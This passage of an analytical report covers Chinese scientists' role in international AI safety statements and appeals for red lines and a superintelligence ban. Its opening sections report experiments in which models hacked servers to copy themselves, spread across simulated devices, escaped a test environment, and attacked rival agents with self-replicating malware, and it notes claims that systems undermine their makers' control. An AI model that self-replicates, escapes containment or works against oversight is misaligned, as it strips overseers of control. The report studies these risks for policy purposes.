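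Other researchers also distinguish easy copying from dangerous copying. On the *SOCK* benchmark (2025), eight models succeeded in 65% of model-task combinations. *SOCK* counts a copy on the same machine as self-replication, but treats a copy on another machine as substantially more complex and more relevant to risk. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working replica on other machines "without human supervision".

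The ten-trial results from 2024 do not meet that standard because the copies were on the same device, and the paper's title overstates them. The Beijing signatories set a lower standard, which did not require the copy to be on another machine, survive for long or cover its own costs. Under their wording, the Fudan systems crossed the line unless providing a computer counts as assistance.

### Replication tests in 2026

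By May 2026, some models could copy themselves to another server without being given access to it. Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, required models to break into the server on their own before installing a working copy of themselves there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused.

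| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

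Claude and GPT run on their makers' computers and could not copy their own files, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead. The Beijing red line covers exact copies and systems of similar or greater ability, so Opus 4.6 did not strictly cross it, despite having the most striking score. The Qwen models scored lower but did cross it, because they copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

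The servers were easy targets, each with a single flaw and no defences. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that large models are too big to move around a monitored network unnoticed. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems are about to overrun the internet, but the signatories' red line would be crossed well before that point. It is also somewhat reassuring that Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, whereas the two systems in the first Fudan study never refused.

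Qwen3.6-27B needed only one graphics processor. A register based on computing power alone would probably omit such a model, which is a strong argument for also registering models by capability, as the signatories had allowed.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports on tests at Anthropic of whether AI could spread across cheap household devices. In a test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 was the only model available for anyone to download that completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2 was made by Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad and whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement. Zhou and Freeman expected much smaller models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of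 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target devices without passwords. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes another limit, which Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The model that spread must therefore have been smaller than the one directing it, so this test matches the Beijing red line less closely than Palisade's does.

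Air and colleagues describe how two leading American companies stopped treating autonomous replication as a reason to hold back a model as evidence of it grew. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a release.

### Can AI improve AI without people?

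Models have become very good at the parts of AI research that have a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test of speeding up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

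Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

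People were still better at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But when the researcher's own next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

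By mid-2026, AI had not crossed the self-improvement part of the red line, at least if "improve" means building a better successor from start to finish. People were still needed, mostly to choose goals and judge results, but models have improved since then.

### The evidence on the other four lines

AI systems have quickly become better at hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, up from apprentice level in 2023. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of a defensive project. Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it, but Air and colleagues also cite an incident in which Mythos exploited real vulnerabilities by itself and escaped from its test environment. Nobody can responsibly test whether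 AI can cause a serious loss by actually causing one. But a system with those skills very likely could, so AI has probably crossed the cyberattack line.

It is harder to judge whether AI systems have crossed the weapons line. AISI compared non-experts who had AI models with others who had only the internet. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, those with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from scratch. That increase is substantial, but a plan for recreating a virus is not a weapon design, and the participants were novices. Under the Beijing rules, the developer would have to prove that its model had not crossed the line, which would be hard given results like these.

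The useful tests for power seeking look at what models choose to do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several, including a 2026 study of whether agents protect themselves and acquire resources in realistic settings. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model competing goals for one piece of software. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reported that the agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Anthropic had designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Whether the attacks count as power seeking depends on a definition that the signatories never supplied. Most people would call them an undue way to gain influence over a shared project, but the agents were trying to finish work that people had given them,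 and they were competing for control of some code.

The IDAIS signatories said in Shanghai in 2025 that some systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their makers' control. That falls short of crossing the Beijing statement's red line on deception, which requires consistent success, because any deception that researchers catch has failed. Developers can also misjudge a model that isn't deceiving them. If the Fudan group is right, OpenAI and Google DeepMind underrated their models' ability to replicate because their tests were too weak.

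## How did the demands change at Venice, Shanghai and London?

After Beijing, the IDAIS scientists worked on how governments could enforce red lines, and later turned to the misuse of AI. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed national AI safety authorities, a heavy burden of proof for developers, and ways for countries to check on each other. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some AI systems already worked against their makers' efforts to control them. In London in April 2026, they wrote mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph.

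### Venice: how to enforce a red line

The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted the third meeting from 5 to 8 September 2024. The meeting's main subject was how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

The signatories called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, such as clean air, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. A laboratory that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI likewise protects people everywhere, but it bears the whole cost and may fall behind rivals that skipped the work. Safety also depends on the most careless country, because an uncontrolled system could do harm far from where it was built. The signatories therefore wanted states to cooperate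 on safety even while competing over capabilities.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a system of oversight for AI developers. For example, a company in Hangzhou training a large model would register it with a national authority, report any accidents, and regularly test it for dangerous abilities. The company would have to do little more if the model stayed below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at which it may be close to crossing a red line.

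If the model crosses the threshold, the company must submit a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it. Outside auditors would check the company's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. After release, automated checks would monitor whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, and would shut the model down if someone used it in a way that violated them.

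The safety case is the hardest part. Engineers in other dangerous industries routinely write safety cases, but they can calculate how often a part such as a valve fails. Nobody can calculate failure rates for a large AI model, and the Venice signatories wrote that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. Until it did, a strict regulator would have to reject every model above the threshold. The proposal therefore amounts in practice to a conditional pause, which is close to what Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had asked for as co-authors in October 2023.

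A government adopting the plan would need an authority that could register models, order audits and stop a training run. CnAISDA, which appeared five months later, is a network of institutions and has no such powers. The national authorities would meet in an international body and agree on minimum safeguards. These would include tripwires, which are warning signs that set off a planned response, though the signatories did not list any. As in Beijing, countries could deny market access to those that broke the rules. The most drastic idea in the text, and one of the vaguest, is a longer-term international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

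No government would accept such limits if it thought its rival was cheating, so the signatories also asked for research on verification. They hoped for ways an inspector could confirm a company's test results, or a country's declaration of its large training runs, without exposing secrets. Their examples were independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms inside AI chips. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to trust monitoring hardware from the other's chip companies. The signatories suggested that researchers from different countries develop the tools together and try to break them.

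Governments and philanthropists would pay for this through funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The demand no longer included the one-third minimum from Oxford and Beijing.

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the co-host's magazine, Noema, called this the group's most substantive consensus so far. The magazine had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim was probably right, because the Oxford and Beijing signatories had said much less about how one country could check another.

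### Shanghai: systems that work against their makers

The fourth meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. Its Chinese partners were Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to IDAIS, the signatories said that some current systems show both "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. This means that the systems are able to do so and sometimes try.

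Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories were still cautious about future systems, writing that advanced ones "may" deceive people and escape control.

They wanted governments to require developers to evaluate their models, have testers attack them to find faults, and monitor them before and after release. A government could put this into law without waiting for new science, but tests prove little about a model that deceives its testers.

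The second demand was for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. These lines would ban actions, whereas most of the Beijing lines ban abilities. To verify one, inspectors in China and the United States would need a test that gives both the same answer. A ban on AI copying itself to another server without permission might work, since servers can keep logs, but the Beijing ban on "unduly" gaining power would not, because inspectors could disagree about what "unduly" means. A government that agreed to verifiable lines would also have to let outsiders see how its companies' systems behave.

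Because testing is weak, the signatories proposed research on systems that are safe by design. Developers would choose methods that rule out certain faults from the start, instead of building a capable model and then looking for its faults. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has begun a small part of this work. According to Concordia AI, researchers on the laboratory's SafeWork-V1 project are exploring formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code, for programs that AI agents write. Such a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the model that wrote it is honest. In 2025 a government could pay for this research, but it couldn't yet require developers to use the results.

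### London: a forecast with a deadline

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The signatories forecast that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the statement in English and Chinese.

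The signatories argued that AI lets more people cause harm and increases how much harm they can cause. Anyone with access to certain frontier systems can now carry out an attack that once took specialists weeks. They named hospitals, water supplies, power grids and air traffic control among the possible targets. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent work could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

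They expected biology to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. There was less evidence about practical work, since by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with only some of the steps.

The main proposal for preventing cyberattacks was to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for those abilities. A model that reached one would go through testing, and the developer would hold back its wider release if necessary. Trusted defenders, such as operating system maintainers, would get access first and repair the flaws the model found. The public would get access later, and users of the most capable models would have to prove their identity. The signatories wanted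 a "legal compact" to fix the thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

To do this, a government would need its own experts who can test frontier models for hacking ability, and a legal basis for delaying a company's product. It would also have to strengthen its critical infrastructure and share information about attacks with other countries. The signatories named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination.

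On biology, the signatories' most practical demand concerned companies that make DNA to order. These companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, but a customer rejected by one company can try another, perhaps abroad. The signatories therefore asked governments to make screening mandatory and coordinate it internationally. They also wanted authorities to have early access to models with dangerous biological abilities, under a tiered system like laboratory safety levels.

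Both sets of proposals are hardest to apply to open models, so they matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Identity checks don't work once people can download a model, so delaying release matters more. For biology, the signatories recommended research on removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. They admitted this would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge.

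The London signatories did not mention red lines. They instead set thresholds that lead to a delay, which may end once developers and defenders have dealt with the danger, whereas a red line is permanent. They also left out the earlier demands for an international body, registration of models and market penalties. The remaining demands were less ambitious and much easier for a government to start on alone.

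The forecast runs until April 2027. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a somewhat different assessment. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Five Eyes on AIs the future of cyber threats*, the most advanced AI operations will probably remain with highly capable states, while wider access makes hacking easier for criminals and activists. Both assessments could be right, because the London signatories wrote only of "certain" state-level capabilities, which also makes their forecast easier to fulfil.

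The English text gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars" and "millions of lives", but the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a mistake, but it means neither version's figures can be treated as the signatories' considered estimate.

### Who signed the five statements

IDAIS lists 11 people from mainland Chinese institutions for Venice and 15 for Shanghai, compared with four for Oxford and 13 for Beijing. For London, Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories. A question mark in the table means a signature is unconfirmed.

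| Name | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Attended; not on list | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Zhang HongJiang | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Huang Tiejun | No | Yes | No | No | ? |
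| Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Tang Jie (Zhipu AI, Tsinghua) | No | No | Yes | No | ? |
| Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Tian Tian (RealAI) | No | Yes | No | Yes | ? |
| Gao Qiqi (Fudan University) | No | No | No | Yes | ? |
| Wei Kai (CAICT) | No | No | No | Yes | ? |

It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Venice statement. *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), published by his own institute, Tsinghua AIR, confirms that he attended, but his name is missing from the list under the statement in an archived copy of the IDAIS site. FAR.AI's online directory of participants, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, labels him a Venice signatory. The directory is less reliable, since it doesn't label Yao a Shanghai signatory even though he is on the Shanghai list.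 Zhang helped found the series and signed both later statements, so the missing name seems more likely to be an oversight than a sign that he disagreed.

Similarly, IDAIS named Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai. He is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers are.

None of the three BAAI leaders who had signed in Beijing signed in Shanghai, and neither did Zeng. BAAI had co-hosted the Beijing meeting, while many of the new signatories in 2025 came from Shanghai institutes. The changes probably reflect who the hosts invited more than changes of mind. The newcomers included Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who had co-written the replication studies, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun.

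The most interesting newcomers in Shanghai were Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute. Concordia AI describes the academy as important in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting.

Their signatures do not commit the ministry to anything, but people in such jobs would probably avoid signing a text they expected their superiors to dislike. At least, staff of an organisation that helps write China's technical standards were willing to say publicly that some AI systems already undermine human control.

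### Why did London concentrate on misuse?

The language changed suddenly in London, where the statement used neither "extinction" nor "existential". In Beijing the signatories had warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks", and in Venice of catastrophe for all of humanity. The Shanghai statement, issued only nine months before London, focused most on loss of control.

New evidence explains part of the change. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, and had refused to release it publicly. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns Cybersecurity Naivety Must End* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain's National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5, was contacting nuclear, water and telecoms operators about the model. The London signatories wrote that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and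 browser, probably referring to Mythos.

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had already published an expert *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in July 2025, which said that AI could make the worst possible biological harm more severe.

So the evidence explains the attention to cyberattacks well, but it doesn't explain why mentions of loss of control nearly disappeared, because the evidence for that risk had also grown. Mythos itself had escaped from a test environment.

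A search for shared state interests explains the omission better. Two governments that distrust each other can still agree that they don't want criminal gangs to shut down their power grids, without accepting a disputed theory about future machines. China had taken this position long before London. In October 2023 its foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative called for countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international organised crime.

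The London signatories' definition of the threat also left out governments' own hackers. In the same month, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named China, Russia and Iran as the main state threats. A statement about attacks by states would have immediately set the participants' governments against each other.

The timing fits too. In May, a month after the meeting, Xi and President Trump agreed to start government talks on AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, wrote in September that the two countries had held no official AI talks since May 2024. The scientists could not have been responding to an agreement made after they met, but their call for states to "recognise the common threat" would be useful to anyone hoping for one.

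Political caution among the Chinese signatories is the weakest explanation, because many of the same people signed stronger statements in China in 2024 and 2025. Talk of AI escaping control may have been awkward for them, since DigiChina's contributors could find no mention of it by Xi before July 2026, but that was equally true when they signed the earlier statements.

Xue was not avoiding the subject either, since he spoke about existential risk at a public event in the US Capitol complex on 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London meeting ended. His institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, publicised this under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Caution about American politics is harder to rule out, because officials who shared Vance's impatience with talk of safety would still listen to a warning about terrorists.

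Concentrating on misuse can neglect the risk that a model misbehaves on its own. Identity checks, for example, may keep a terrorist from using a model but don't address this risk. Testing before release can help with both risks if testers look for both. The signatories presented the cyber problem as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control, and asked governments to prepare before new capabilities arrive.

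### Chinese experts in reports that demand less

Many of the same Chinese experts have worked on documents that describe risks or research needs but leave policy to others. Comparing these documents with the IDAIS statements helps show how much signing an IDAIS statement commits a person to.

The International AI Safety Report is an evidence review commissioned by the British government and led by Bengio. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, contributed to the 2026 edition. It covers what AI can do, the risks, and ways to manage them. It does not make policy recommendations, according to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An expert could therefore contribute to the report while opposing every measure in the Venice statement.

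The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that came out of a conference on 26 April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended along with representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers wanted to identify research that people broadly agree is valuable (Singapore Conference on AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025).

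*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers topics including better audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to assess the risk of losing control. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin helped plan it, and Zhang HongJiang, Lu Chaochao and Brian Tse are among its authors.

A research agenda doesn't require anyone to slow down or submit to inspection, which probably makes it easier for companies to join. The second edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had contributors from Huawei and Ant Group as well as Tsinghua, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No one from Huawei or Ant Group had signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Their participation shows that large Chinese companies will put their names to safety research, but not whether they would accept a regulator with the power to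 stop a training run.

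## Which Chinese scientists backed the 2025 calls for AI red lines and a ban on superintelligence?

In the autumn of 2025, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed a public appeal for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. A second appeal that autumn called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed it, and according to a press report, so did Zhang Ya-Qin. It is unconfirmed whether Zeng or Xue signed the second appeal, although Zeng has since argued in the Communist Party's main newspaper for slowing down.

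### A deadline for red lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the first appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. The *Global Call* warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and unemployment. It calls on governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

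By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed the red lines call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. BAAI signed as an organisation, as did Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Zhipu. An institution's signature is harder to dismiss as one professor's private opinion, particularly when the institution is state-backed. BAAI's support also makes disagreement a less likely reason for its leaders' absence from the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

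The signatories did not choose any particular red lines. The organisers suggest examples but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. One example closely follows the Beijing red line on self-copying and self-improvement. Others concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring and mass surveillance.

Yao and the others did not demand a ban on mass surveillance, which would be awkward for a professor at a Chinese state university to do. The organisers say their examples of red lines may not reflect every signatory's views. They also point out that all 193 UNESCO members, including China, had already adopted the principle against mass surveillance in a 2021 recommendation.

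The organisers propose enforcement through a treaty that governments would write into national law, with licences, audits and severe penalties. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that companies and countries complied.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the second appeal on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

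The institute mentions extinction only in the introduction, in a list of concerns people have raised that also includes economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Someone could therefore sign mainly because they fear mass unemployment. By contrast, the 2023 sentence about extinction named the risk but did not specify a policy.

More than 800 people had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence by the day of its release, and about 65,000 by the end of the month. In its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute names Yao among the scientists and Zhang Peng among the company executives. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Neither piece mentions Zeng or Xue, but both name only some of the signatories.

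| Name | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes, according to a press report |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Xue Lan | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | His company signed | Yes |

Zhang Peng was the only member of any company's leadership who had signed when the institute tallied signatures at eight leading AI companies for its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had.

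Three weeks before the statement came out, Zhang Peng said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to put a date on. He thought AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many, The Express Tribune reported. If he believed that, calling for a prohibition meant very little sacrifice for his company, Zhipu, at the time. It could mean more now, because by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), and a model that trains itself is a plausible step towards the superintelligence he had asked governments to prohibit.

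### How the prohibition differs from a red line

Under the Beijing red lines, a developer could keep making its models better at mathematics, law and medicine, as long as the models avoided a few dangerous abilities and behaviours. The proposed ban on superintelligence would instead stop a developer at a general level of ability, even if the system had never done anything harmful. The ban could also be lifted, whereas the red lines would apply regardless of any benefit.

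The signatories did not say who would decide that the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. A broad consensus could mean two-thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and it is unclear whether those who work for AI companies would count. Public buy-in is even harder to define. The signatories did not specify which country's public has to agree, and a government that controls its press, as China's does, could announce strong support at any time.

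Zeng's views suggest that the scientific condition might be hard to meet. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports him telling the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that people will never be able to build a mathematically safe AI. If he is right and scientists insisted on proof, the nominally temporary ban would never end. They might accept less than proof, as engineers do with aircraft, but the superintelligence statement sets no standard.

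Verification is just as difficult. Nobody can confirm that a system outperforms all humans at nearly everything until someone has built it, and by then the ban has failed. Inspectors would need an earlier warning sign, such as the computing power used in a training run or the share of AI research that AI does by itself. The IDAIS signatories in Venice had asked for research on how to check a country's large training runs, but the superintelligence statement doesn't mention verification.

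### Objections to a ban

Vagueness is therefore a fair complaint. Stuart Russell, who signed, replied that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. On his reading, the proposal mainly requires developers to show their systems are safe before building them, which is close to what the Beijing signatories wanted. That reading makes the proposal more reasonable, but it doesn't quite fit the text, which uses the word "prohibition" and requires public consent as well as safety.

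A better defence is that the statement was meant to show how many people shared a concern, not to work as a law. The institute kept the text short for that reason, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. But a government that agreed with every word would still have to draft nearly all of the law itself.

Many Americans object that the United States would stop and China would not. The usual reply is a deal like nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept the same limits and verify each other's compliance (Fortune, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the gravest risks will eventually require cooperation, but doubts that China is willing to make robust commitments on AI safety and keep them (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

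Yao's signature only slightly weakens this objection. It is evidence that a very senior Chinese scientist wants the limit to apply to everyone, including Chinese laboratories. But he cannot make commitments for Beijing, and few other Chinese people signed. Asia Times described the signatories as mostly Western and contrasted their worries with Chinese discourse.

Others fear losing the benefits of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but that companies are instead racing towards smarter-than-human AI designed to replace people (The Jakarta Post, 2025). This answer works if developers can build the tools without approaching superintelligence. If the same general-purpose models lead to both, stopping early enough to be safe means losing or delaying some cures. Someone who thinks extinction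 is a real possibility could still accept the delay, because people can recover from a late discovery.

### Zeng Yi in the People's Daily

Zeng used a similar distinction to make the case for caution to Chinese readers. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, published his conversation with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). On 12 February, *China Daily* published what appear to be excerpts from the same conversation in English, as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

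Zeng described AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses. He said superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people often could not follow. Nobody knows whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Its abilities could amplify even a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

He also thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main method of teaching AI human values, would probably fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This requires people to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do when a system is far cleverer than they are. Zeng hoped that a superintelligence could instead develop empathy and altruism itself.

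That hope is the weakest part of his argument because he did not explain how to achieve it or how anyone would check that it had been achieved. His emphasis on consciousness is also unnecessary. A system could competently pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, and the Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence only by its ability at cognitive tasks.

Zeng's policy advice was mild: "It is better to slow down a bit" than to chase quick success and end up in an irreversible situation. He said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, called for an effective international institution, and praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative. He does not endorse the prohibition in the English excerpts. China Daily's editors mentioned the open letter and its scientific supporters in their introduction to the excerpts, but did not identify Zeng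 as one of them.

The editors added that the views did not necessarily represent those of China Daily. Newspapers routinely attach such notes to opinion pieces, so this one doesn't signal disapproval, but it does mean that the interview can't be cited as Chinese policy. The Chinese version is more informative because *People's Daily* published it for readers at home a month before the English excerpts appeared, so the interview was not just for foreigners. Its editors are unlikely to have given Zeng the space if the Party had considered the argument off limits, though that doesn't show whether any leader agreed with him.

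### A legal power to stop, and a low priority

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that he cited leading AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence threatening human survival. He wanted strict criteria to prevent abuse of the suspension power. His proposal would apply only in China, but it is more concrete than the superintelligence statement because it specifies who could stop development. Zhou conceded that Chinese lawyers do not yet agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

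Zeng was working on an international version. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. With about 40 contributors, they proposed emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models after identifying a catastrophic risk. But official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

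The same month, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, gave loss of control of AGI a "medium-low" priority. Its researchers thought the harm could be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and they recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai four months earlier. The two positions are compatible if he believes systems already resist control in small ways but disaster is still far off. But CAICT is unlikely to push for a ban while it gives the risk such a low priority.

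Some Chinese experts object less to the warnings than to Americans taking the lead on them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that many thought China already had a fairly comprehensive AI governance system, while the United States lacked even a basic federal framework. Others argued that if Washington was worried, it should start by regulating at home. This is a reasonable point about credibility, but it doesn't address Yao's and Zeng's concerns, which apply to Chinese systems as well.

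### Will governments meet the 2026 deadline?

Chinese scholars took up part of the red lines agenda in January 2026, when Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding launched a research project called "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails". The researchers plan to compare existing guardrails, find where countries agree and differ, and propose ways to agree on a shared set and put it into practice. The institute's director, Jia Qingguo, said the world had to address AI's risks to avoid "a disaster unparalleled in history" (Zhang Yunbi, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*, China Daily, 2026).

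Jia is a scholar of international relations, so concern about catastrophe had spread beyond computer scientists. However, "guardrails" is a broader term than "red lines" and can include rules that aren't prohibitions. A research project also has its own timetable, and the Global Call's deadline was only eleven months away.

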